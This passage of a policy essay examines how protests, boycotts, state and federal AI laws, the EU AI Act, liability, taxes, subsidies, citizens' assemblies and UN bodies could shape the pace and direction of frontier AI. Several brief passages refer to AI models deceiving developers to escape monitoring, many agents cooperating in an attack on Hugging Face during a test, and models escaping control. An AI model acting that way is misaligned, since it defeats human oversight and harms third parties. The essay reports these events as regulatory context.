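Opposition had stopped projects well before these votes. Data Center Watch, run by an AI security firm, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that local opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. These figures overstate the effect on AI, since a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer can try another town.

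In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a huge data center that planned to use city water. The residents did not stop the project, which kept its site outside the city, but they did get the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water. Nationally, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still planned to spend about 80% more in 2026 than in 2025. Local bans have clearly affected where companies build, but there is little sign yet that they have reduced the total amount of building. That could change if whole states adopt them.

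The votes are also weak evidence of what people think about AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' main concerns. In a survey reported in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, only 14% named a negative view of AI as their top concern about data centres. Companies can address many of the other complaints without slowing down. In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged to build their own energy supply so that households would not pay for it.

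Politicians have made the same distinction. When Sanders first backed a national pause on data centres in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked rejected it. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses on data centres, but likely presidential candidates were still avoiding his call to pause AI, Axios reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

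### Petitions and boycotts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people soon signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

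The institute also commissioned a poll, in which just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By that measure the public has not consented, but the leading companies are still trying to build superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill would turn the demand for a ban into law, though nobody has shown that the statement led to the bill.

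Consumers have had a faster but narrower effect. When OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The next day Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days OpenAI added explicit limits on domestic surveillance to the agreement. Employees and the press were also criticising the deal, so the boycott was probably only part of the reason.

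ChatGPT still had its billion weekly users in August, so any lasting loss was small. A boycott of one company can change its conduct on a particular issue, such as surveillance, but is a poor way to slow AI development. Most people who leave ChatGPT were not paying for it, and those who move their subscriptions to Claude still fund a frontier developer.

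## What can laws, courts and public money change?

Unlike a boycott, a law can bind every frontier developer in a country. Governments can also make companies pay for the harm they cause, tax some business decisions more than others, and fund work that customers wouldn't pay for.

| Instrument | What it mainly changes | How it alters a company's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish safety plans and report incidents | Pace, slightly | Breaking a published promise brings fines and bad publicity |
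| Power to block a model | Pace | A finished model earns nothing until the regulator is satisfied |
| Limit on capability growth | Pace | A company can slow down without rivals overtaking it |
| Liability | Pace and use | Harm to outsiders becomes a cost |
| Taxes on labour and capital | Direction and use | Employers save more or less by replacing people |
| Research subsidies | Direction | Work with poor customers can become profitable |
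| Public procurement | Use, sometimes direction | Meeting the state's conditions wins a contract |
| Publicly funded models | Direction | Nobody needs to expect a profit |

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier AI developers. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American think tank AEI.

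California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They cannot punish employees who warn of danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

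New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will also require an annual independent audit. No other state requires one, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these laws lets a state stop a company from building or releasing a model. Some legislators had wanted stricter laws. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable for some harms. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and they removed the ban in 2026.

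In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported all three state laws, but he thinks disclosure is no longer enough.

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so SB 53 mainly makes it harder to abandon a framework quietly, since a company that changes one has to publish its reasons.

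The state laws generally define an incident as an event that causes actual harm, such as injury or loss of property, though they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft from June 2026 left out both the harm requirement and the provision on deception.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. It presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

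Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of even nine months' sales would be about $1 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't stop a company in San Francisco from training the model or using it in its own offices.

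The Act also regulates how AI is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for risky uses, such as sorting job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of those conditions by up to 16 months. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, writes in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that competition for investment makes governments reluctant to impose rules that might drive AI companies away.

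The fear that developers will move away seems exaggerated when a law covers any company that sells in a market, wherever it is based. A developer that moved its headquarters out of Europe would still have to obey the AI Act to serve European customers. In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed since SB 53 passed. Companies more often hold a product back. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, while it released them elsewhere. That changed where people could use the models but not what Meta built.

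### The attempt to override the states

A federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, so President Trump tried to discourage such regulation by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered onerous.

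A president cannot cancel a state law on his own, and the order did not stop states from regulating frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, Illinois passed its law in 2026, and California's law remains in force. The order may have deterred other states, but its effect is hard to measure because legislatures drop bills for many reasons.

Congress then considered pre-emption in exchange for federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could cover all three frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress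 Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*). A Senate draft in September also included pre-emption, along with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, the three main proposals in Congress all left stronger state laws in place.

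### Three bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models, but only one would let the government limit how fast AI improves.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsor** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
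| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Power to block** | Government may block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary may block release, with emergency powers to halt a model |
| **Limit on capability growth** | None | None | Regulator may set one |

The MONITOR Act would reverse the effect of official delay. If officials have a power to block, a model goes on sale unless they act in time, but if the model needs a licence, it stays off the market until they approve it. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to judge a model against.

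The SAFE AI Act would reach further into the companies because its evaluators would test a model before staff could use it internally. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for OpenAI's July attack, which happened during a test. The draft also includes civil penalties, and Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that states could build on, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

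Its most unusual provision would let the regulator limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Inputs such as computing are easier to measure than capability, but a fixed limit on them becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If engineers learn to get three times as much from each chip within a year, a company at the limit could then train a model that would have needed three times the computing a year earlier.

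In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that nobody yet knows how pacing would work as a rule, and fears that politicians will adopt a flawed version in a crisis. The SAFE AI Act leaves the regulator to work that out, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the scenario Gan used for his model, AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months.

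Critics of limits say that companies would move their work abroad, or that China would overtake them. Moving would be slow, because a frontier developer needs chips that the US government already controls, as well as enormous data centres. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a limit at home would also slow China, to the extent that its companies copy or steal American work.

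None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump opposes a slowdown and can veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires two thirds of both houses.

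The White House has tightened its approach without waiting for Congress. Trump's June 2026 order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write into law what the administration now does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Without a statute, a later president could drop these measures or use them to favour friendly companies.

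### Do regulators know enough, and do big companies gain?

Amodei takes seriously Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He proposes a system copied from aviation, in which qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). The government could block a model only on those grounds, so officials would not have to judge whether it was useful or worth its price, which the market does better.

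Regulators would still need skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the requirement in one such plan binds only as far as the regulator can keep up with new releases. The June draft would have given the federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would pay for 250 people at the $400,000 that Anthropic offers for junior jobs, leaving nothing for computers. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which also has a role in testing models, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, the Brennan Center reports. Regulators' ignorance therefore results partly from how much governments choose to spend.

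Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from small ones, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and audits. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. The cost of an audit is also unlikely to stop a company that can pay billions for chips.

Large companies gain more when they write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business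 interests had won. Amodei's proposals six weeks later were stricter, perhaps partly because of this criticism.

### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

A court can make a company pay for harm that it would otherwise ignore. Suppose that releasing a model two months early would earn a company an extra $50 million, but would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm to other people. The added expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.

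If the company never has to pay for the damage, it gains $50 million by hurrying. If it has to pay for all of it, it expects a net loss of $50 million and waits. But if victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, the company would expect to pay $30 million and would still hurry. Victims would have to win more than half the time to make it wait.

Bankruptcy also weakens liability. A company worth $4 billion could not pay out more than that, so even if it were sure to be held liable, its expected costs would rise by just $40 million. Governments can partly solve this by requiring companies to carry insurance, as the United States does with operators of nuclear power stations, but insurance would not cover an accident that left nobody alive to claim.

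Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because officials do not need to know in advance which precautions a company should take. The company usually knows more about its models than officials do, and liability gives it a reason to find the cheapest way to avoid harm. But a court must decide afterwards who caused the damage, which is difficult when an AI agent acts on a customer's instructions. The SAFE AI Act would partly settle this by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

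California is testing existing law. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Courts generally don't hold a company responsible for carelessness if no reasonable person could have expected the harm, so OpenAI may be able to argue that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in this way. That argument will be much harder to make for a developer that has a similar accident next year.

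The case is less than three weeks old, and a judgment could take years. If California wins, developers will have to account for the risk of testing a model as well as selling it. Lawsuits can also change a company's conduct before any judgment, as when Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations with minors while families were suing it.

### Taxes on people and machines

Taxes affect whether employers buy AI to help their staff or to replace them. The bank in the earlier example replaces a clerk because she costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $25. If $6 of her cost is tax and the government abolishes that tax, she costs $24 and keeps her job. A tax of more than $5 an hour on the machine would have the same effect. Developers who expect many employers to keep their clerks have more reason to build tools for clerks.

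American taxes favour machines over workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax rate was more than 25% on labour but only about 5% on equipment and software. A 2025 law permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which also makes data centres cheaper.

Cheaper machines don't always reduce employment. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), by E. Mark Curtis and colleagues, found that an earlier version of this tax break led American factories to buy more equipment and employ more people, because lower costs allowed them to expand. That result may not apply to an AI agent that does a whole job. A tax on AI would be hard to design, because the same bill from Anthropic can pay for software that assists one employee and replaces another.

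Amodei suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would fund income support by taxing relevant companies or capital gains. The tax incentives could affect how firms use AI, while income support would share the proceeds without doing much to change what companies build.

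### Paying for what the market neglects

Subsidies can make neglected work profitable enough for a company to choose. In the earlier example, a company gained 20 from software for law firms and lost 5 on treatments for a disease of poor countries. A subsidy of slightly more than 25 for the treatments would lead the company to choose them instead and raise society's net benefit from 80 to 280.

Public money has steered AI in this way at least once. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had measured over decades, largely with public grants, and put in a free database. DeepMind supplied the method and the computing but could not have afforded to produce the data. The effect also appears more generally in medicine, where Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019) that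 an extra $10 million of American public funding for health research led to about three more patents by private companies.

Public spending on AI is small beside private spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about $2 billion a day in 2026. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for open AI models for science, which is less than two hours of that spending. The European Union's planned €20 billion for very large AI computing centres equals less than two weeks of it. Subsidies on this scale can get particular systems built, especially ones that need data more than chips, but they can't redirect the industry.

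### Governments as customers and builders

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. Ramos puts public procurement at about 13% of GDP in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and wants contracts to require safety tests and a way for people to challenge harmful automated decisions. But most of that money goes on things like roads and medicines, so the figure overstates governments' power over AI companies.

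Government purchasing has shaped a technology when the state was nearly the only customer. In 1962 the US government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37% and the average price of a circuit had dropped from $50 to $2.33, according to figures collected by the economist John Tilton. Government orders paid for the chip industry's expensive early years. AI developers already have other customers, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US agencies for $1, which leaves the government little payment to withhold. A government may also use its contracts to demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

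Ramos also suggests that countries invest in smaller, open models for local languages and needs. Switzerland has done this. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus and published its weights, training data and methods. About 40% of the training text was not in English. The text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak. The developers also left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. Few private companies would have expected to profit from these choices.

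Apertus was never a frontier model. Its larger version has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 15 trillion words and parts of words. That training required about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sixteenth of California's threshold. Other public projects are similarly modest. The Latvian company Tilde used computing time awarded by the European Commission to build a model for smaller European languages. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies, has a budget of €37.4 million.

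There is no good evidence that these models have changed what OpenAI or Anthropic builds, but they do give other countries a fallback. A Swiss hospital could keep running Apertus on its own computers if the US government cut off access to American models, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

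## Could people decide directly, across borders?

National laws give most of the world's people no say over what a company in San Francisco builds. Landemore and Tang propose a global *citizens' assembly*, in which people chosen by lot would hear evidence, deliberate and decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

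A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had set out a way to reach such an assembly in three stages:

1. **A mass consultation.** Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months and show where regions disagree.
2. **An online deliberation.** People discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI systems as facilitators.
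3. **Assemblies.** Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

She would rather begin with in-person meetings but fears there isn't time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month, so their owners could consult the public faster than any government.

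This would also put AI companies in charge of a consultation about themselves. Landemore acknowledges that their models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every summary leaves something out, and that people should be able to trace what happened to their answers and contest the result.

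Landemore also accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. But women in many countries waited more than a century for that correction, and nobody could correct a decision to build an AI system that people can't switch off.

### Why would governments and companies comply?

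No court could enforce the result. Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners cite the declaration, and states that violate it damage their reputations. She also thinks countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That threat is weakest against the United States, which controls the supply of the best chips.

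In their September essay, Landemore and Tang also argue that an assembly could be the independent witness that rivals need before they trust each other to slow down. Its members could not inspect a data centre, but they could decide how much risk is acceptable and question the inspectors in public. It is doubtful that Beijing and Washington would both trust it. The Chinese members would have to return home to a government that punishes dissent, and Chinese officials might suspect the organisers of Western sympathies.

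### How an assembly chosen by lot works

Organisers usually hold two lotteries. They first invite a large random sample of the population, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019. About 1,700 people volunteered, and the organisers chose 110. The second lottery can correct for differences in age or income, but not as easily for whatever makes some people more willing to volunteer than others.

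*Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes assemblies of 40 to 800 members, who often spend 40 hours or more on the issue and can be paid for their time. They question experts and interested parties, discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

A small assembly detects large majorities much more reliably than narrow ones. Suppose 60% of humanity would favour a slowdown after hearing the evidence. A purely random assembly of 100 people would then have about a 97% chance of producing a majority for it. If only 52% would favour it, the chance falls to about 62%. An assembly that splits 52 to 48 should therefore not settle the pace of AI for everyone.

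The Global Assembly on climate tried this on a global scale in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 points on a world map by lottery, giving densely populated places a higher chance. Local organisations recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 members from among them. The members met online for 68 hours with interpreters. They presented a declaration at that year's climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had promised to act on it.

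In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that a lasting global citizens’ assembly was being set up, again starting with climate. They hoped it could also take up AI.

### What earlier assemblies achieved

People can change their minds in these meetings. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend and compared them with a similar group who stayed at home. The share of participating Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to enter legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. Democrats also moved away from some of their party's more ambitious spending proposals.

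A change of opinion doesn't prove better judgement, which is harder to measure. One test is whether other citizens agree with the result after their own debate. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of its members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to lift the ban. But in March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care based on a later assembly's proposals, though politicians had changed the assembly's wording.

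Governments adopt many of the recommendations assemblies make when the subject is modest. In about three quarters of the 55 cases the OECD could trace, the authorities had carried out more than half of the proposals. Most of these cases concerned local or regional matters such as planning. Authorities that ignored an assembly may also have been less willing to report it.

The record is worse on larger questions. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 French citizens "without filter". He accepted 146 of their 149 proposals in 2020, but his government then weakened many of them. In 2021 the citizens gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. A citizens' assembly on AI would ask governments and companies to give up far more than the climate convention did.

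The European Union has shown that citizens' assemblies can work across languages. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of them, counts ten European panels with about 2,000 members in total. Another panel, on protecting democracy, finished in November 2026. The European Commission welcomed its recommendations but still decides which of them to follow.

### From consulting people to giving them the decision

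AI companies have run trials of their own. To compare them, it helps to distinguish asking people for their views from letting them decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six levels based on how much power a company or government has handed over, and illustrates them with rules on how AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Who controls the rules on persuasion |
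|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| **1** | Advises | The company interprets the advice as it likes |
| **2** | Writes the rules | They apply unless the company uses a set procedure to change or veto them |
| **3** | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply them if it can |
| **4** | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises, such as plans to release a certain kind of model |
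| **5** | Governs itself | The public also decides when and how such processes take place |

Switzerland's popular initiatives resemble level 4. If campaigners collect 100,000 valid signatures, the government must hold a binding vote, even if it dislikes the question. One such initiative led to the 2005 ban on genetically modified crops.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because a process with badly informed or unrepresentative members could bind everyone to a poor decision. They therefore also judge the quality of the process, whether the company can commit itself, and whether the public knows about and trusts the process.

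### What the companies tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on each other's suggestions and could add their own. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles and found it less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic also used one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to train a model it released.

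In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications and gave each $100,000 to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The teams produced prototypes, and in 2025 OpenAI followed up by surveying more than 1,000 people around the world, who compared possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI then changed some of the written rules that guide its models but rejected other proposals, including one on political messages tailored to particular audiences.

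Meta did the most to bring people together to talk. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality service. Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, covered chatbots, including how open they should be with users and how long they should keep data. In 2025 Meta and several other companies took part in a Stanford forum in which about 500 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents.

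| Trial | Did it change a product? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public principles, 2023 | Yes, one principle in a released model | 1 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | No known change | 1 at most |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Slightly, through its rules for models | 1 |
| Meta's forums, 2022 to 2024 | No change that outsiders can clearly trace | 1 |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | No known change | 0 |

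Anthropic's interviews were by far the largest of these efforts. In one week, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to get from it. But the users never discussed anything with each other or reached a decision, so this was closer to market research than to democracy. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from Claude and some outside experts, but without involving the public.

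Governments have not gone much further. In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on AI to all its residents. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting safety rules, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The report will "help guide" policy, which puts it at level 1. Because participants chose to join, they were probably more interested in AI than most Californians. Tino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's head of global affairs, was a key figure in designing the programme, according to Gardels in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, so at least one person near the top of a frontier company knows how such consultations work.

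### Democracy without the politics

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the companies chose a very convenient kind of democracy. In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, he wrote that OpenAI's grants offered "a thin patina of legitimacy". OpenAI wanted advice on questions it found awkward, such as when a chatbot should criticise a public figure, but did not ask who should decide when to release a model or who should get the money.

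Those decisions are going to AI companies instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. Austin notes that they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That body answers to a federal regulator, but the AI companies' version would not.

Farrell's deeper objection, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A group that resembles the public can accurately report what the public thinks. But the public has not authorised the group to act for it, and cannot hold the group to account because its members go home when the meeting ends. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Hahrie Han would rather study the lasting groups through which citizens act together.

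His preferred model is the Hollywood actors' strike of 2023. The studios wanted permanent rights to AI copies of actors. After several months on strike, the actors' union won an agreement that gave its members some control over such copies and a share of the gains. The union won these terms because it had the power to stop production, not because anyone had asked for its advice.

The objection is very strong against the trials so far, because the company chose each question and could ignore the answer. It is weaker against an assembly with legal powers. A jury is also a small group of strangers who go home afterwards, yet people accept its verdicts because the law authorises it. Bargaining helps only people who have something to withhold. Actors could shut down a film, but a farmer in Peru cannot stop OpenAI from training a model. An assembly chosen by lot might be the only body in which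 that farmer has a chance of a seat.

### Who frames the evidence?

Organisers can influence an assembly through the topics they choose and the time they give each one, without telling anyone how to vote. Members who spend three days hearing about new cancer treatments and twenty minutes hearing about loss of control will probably reach a different view of the pace of AI from members who hear the reverse. A forum post, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, raises the concern that safety would not come up in most countries unless organisers put it on the agenda. It gives the hypothetical example of a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later. Politicians could have cited its conclusions for decades.

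Several safeguards would help. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could each choose an equal number of witnesses, and the assembly could call others. Organisers could publish all the evidence. Two assemblies with different organisers could consider the same question separately, which would show how much the organisers had affected the answer. A new assembly could reopen the question every year or two, so that one early judgement doesn't last for decades.

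It also matters which questions an assembly gets. Ordinary citizens can't judge whether an alignment test works, but nobody has special expertise in how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026) suggests that an assembly could set limits before an emergency so that officials can act quickly within them. The assembly could later review whether officials stayed within those limits. This partly answers the complaint that assemblies are too slow for AI.

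### A right to contest decisions

People could also have a right to challenge a company's decisions after it has made them. Unlike the company trials, this would let people choose the question. The company would have to give its reasons, and an independent body could order it to reconsider or stop.

Parts of such a system exist. European data protection law lets people contest some decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, such as refusing a loan. Since 2020 Meta's Oversight Board has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, but treats its advice on general policy as optional. The board shows that a company can bind itself to such rulings, though the public doesn't choose the board's members.

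Neither system covers the decision to train or release a frontier model. When users objected to losing GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI voluntarily restored it for paying subscribers. If there had been a right to contest, users could have demanded a hearing, and so could people who had never used ChatGPT but feared its effects.

This would work well for decisions that a company makes often and can reverse. It would do little about a dangerous model once it had escaped, so a serious challenge would have to be able to suspend a release or a training run until it was heard. Companies would reasonably worry that rivals might file challenges just to delay them. Outsiders would also need to know about a training run in time to object, but companies usually keep such plans secret.

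### What the United Nations can do

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. No more than two may come from the same country. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel publishes a yearly summary of the evidence, but it may not use its reports to tell governments what to do.

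The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Governments can compare policies there, but they don't negotiate binding rules. The General Assembly also limited the Dialogue to non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that the United States and China fear most.

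Neither body can inspect a data centre, demand a test or delay a model. But both can make it harder for governments to dispute basic facts, as the UN's climate panel did. They also include more than a hundred countries that earlier AI initiatives left out.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that held events around the Geneva meeting, wants to build citizens' deliberation into the Dialogue. *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), from Connected by Data, one of the campaign's supporters, included a model that combines a global assembly chosen by lot with community assemblies that people organise themselves. The UN could adopt this model without a treaty, but the assemblies could only advise the Dialogue, which has no power over companies.

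The UN Security Council, which can bind states, discussed AI on 23 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for global cooperation (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). OpenAI's Altman warned the Council that people "could lose control of the future to AI". In the same week, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026). But the United States and China can each veto any binding decision, and Trump had just rejected global rules.

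Guterres is leaving after ten years as Secretary-General. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. A Secretary-General can convene an assembly and publicise its findings, but cannot make a company follow them. The same vetoes apply to the appointment, so a candidate who promised to restrain American companies would be unlikely to get the job.

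### One state, one vote or one person, one vote?

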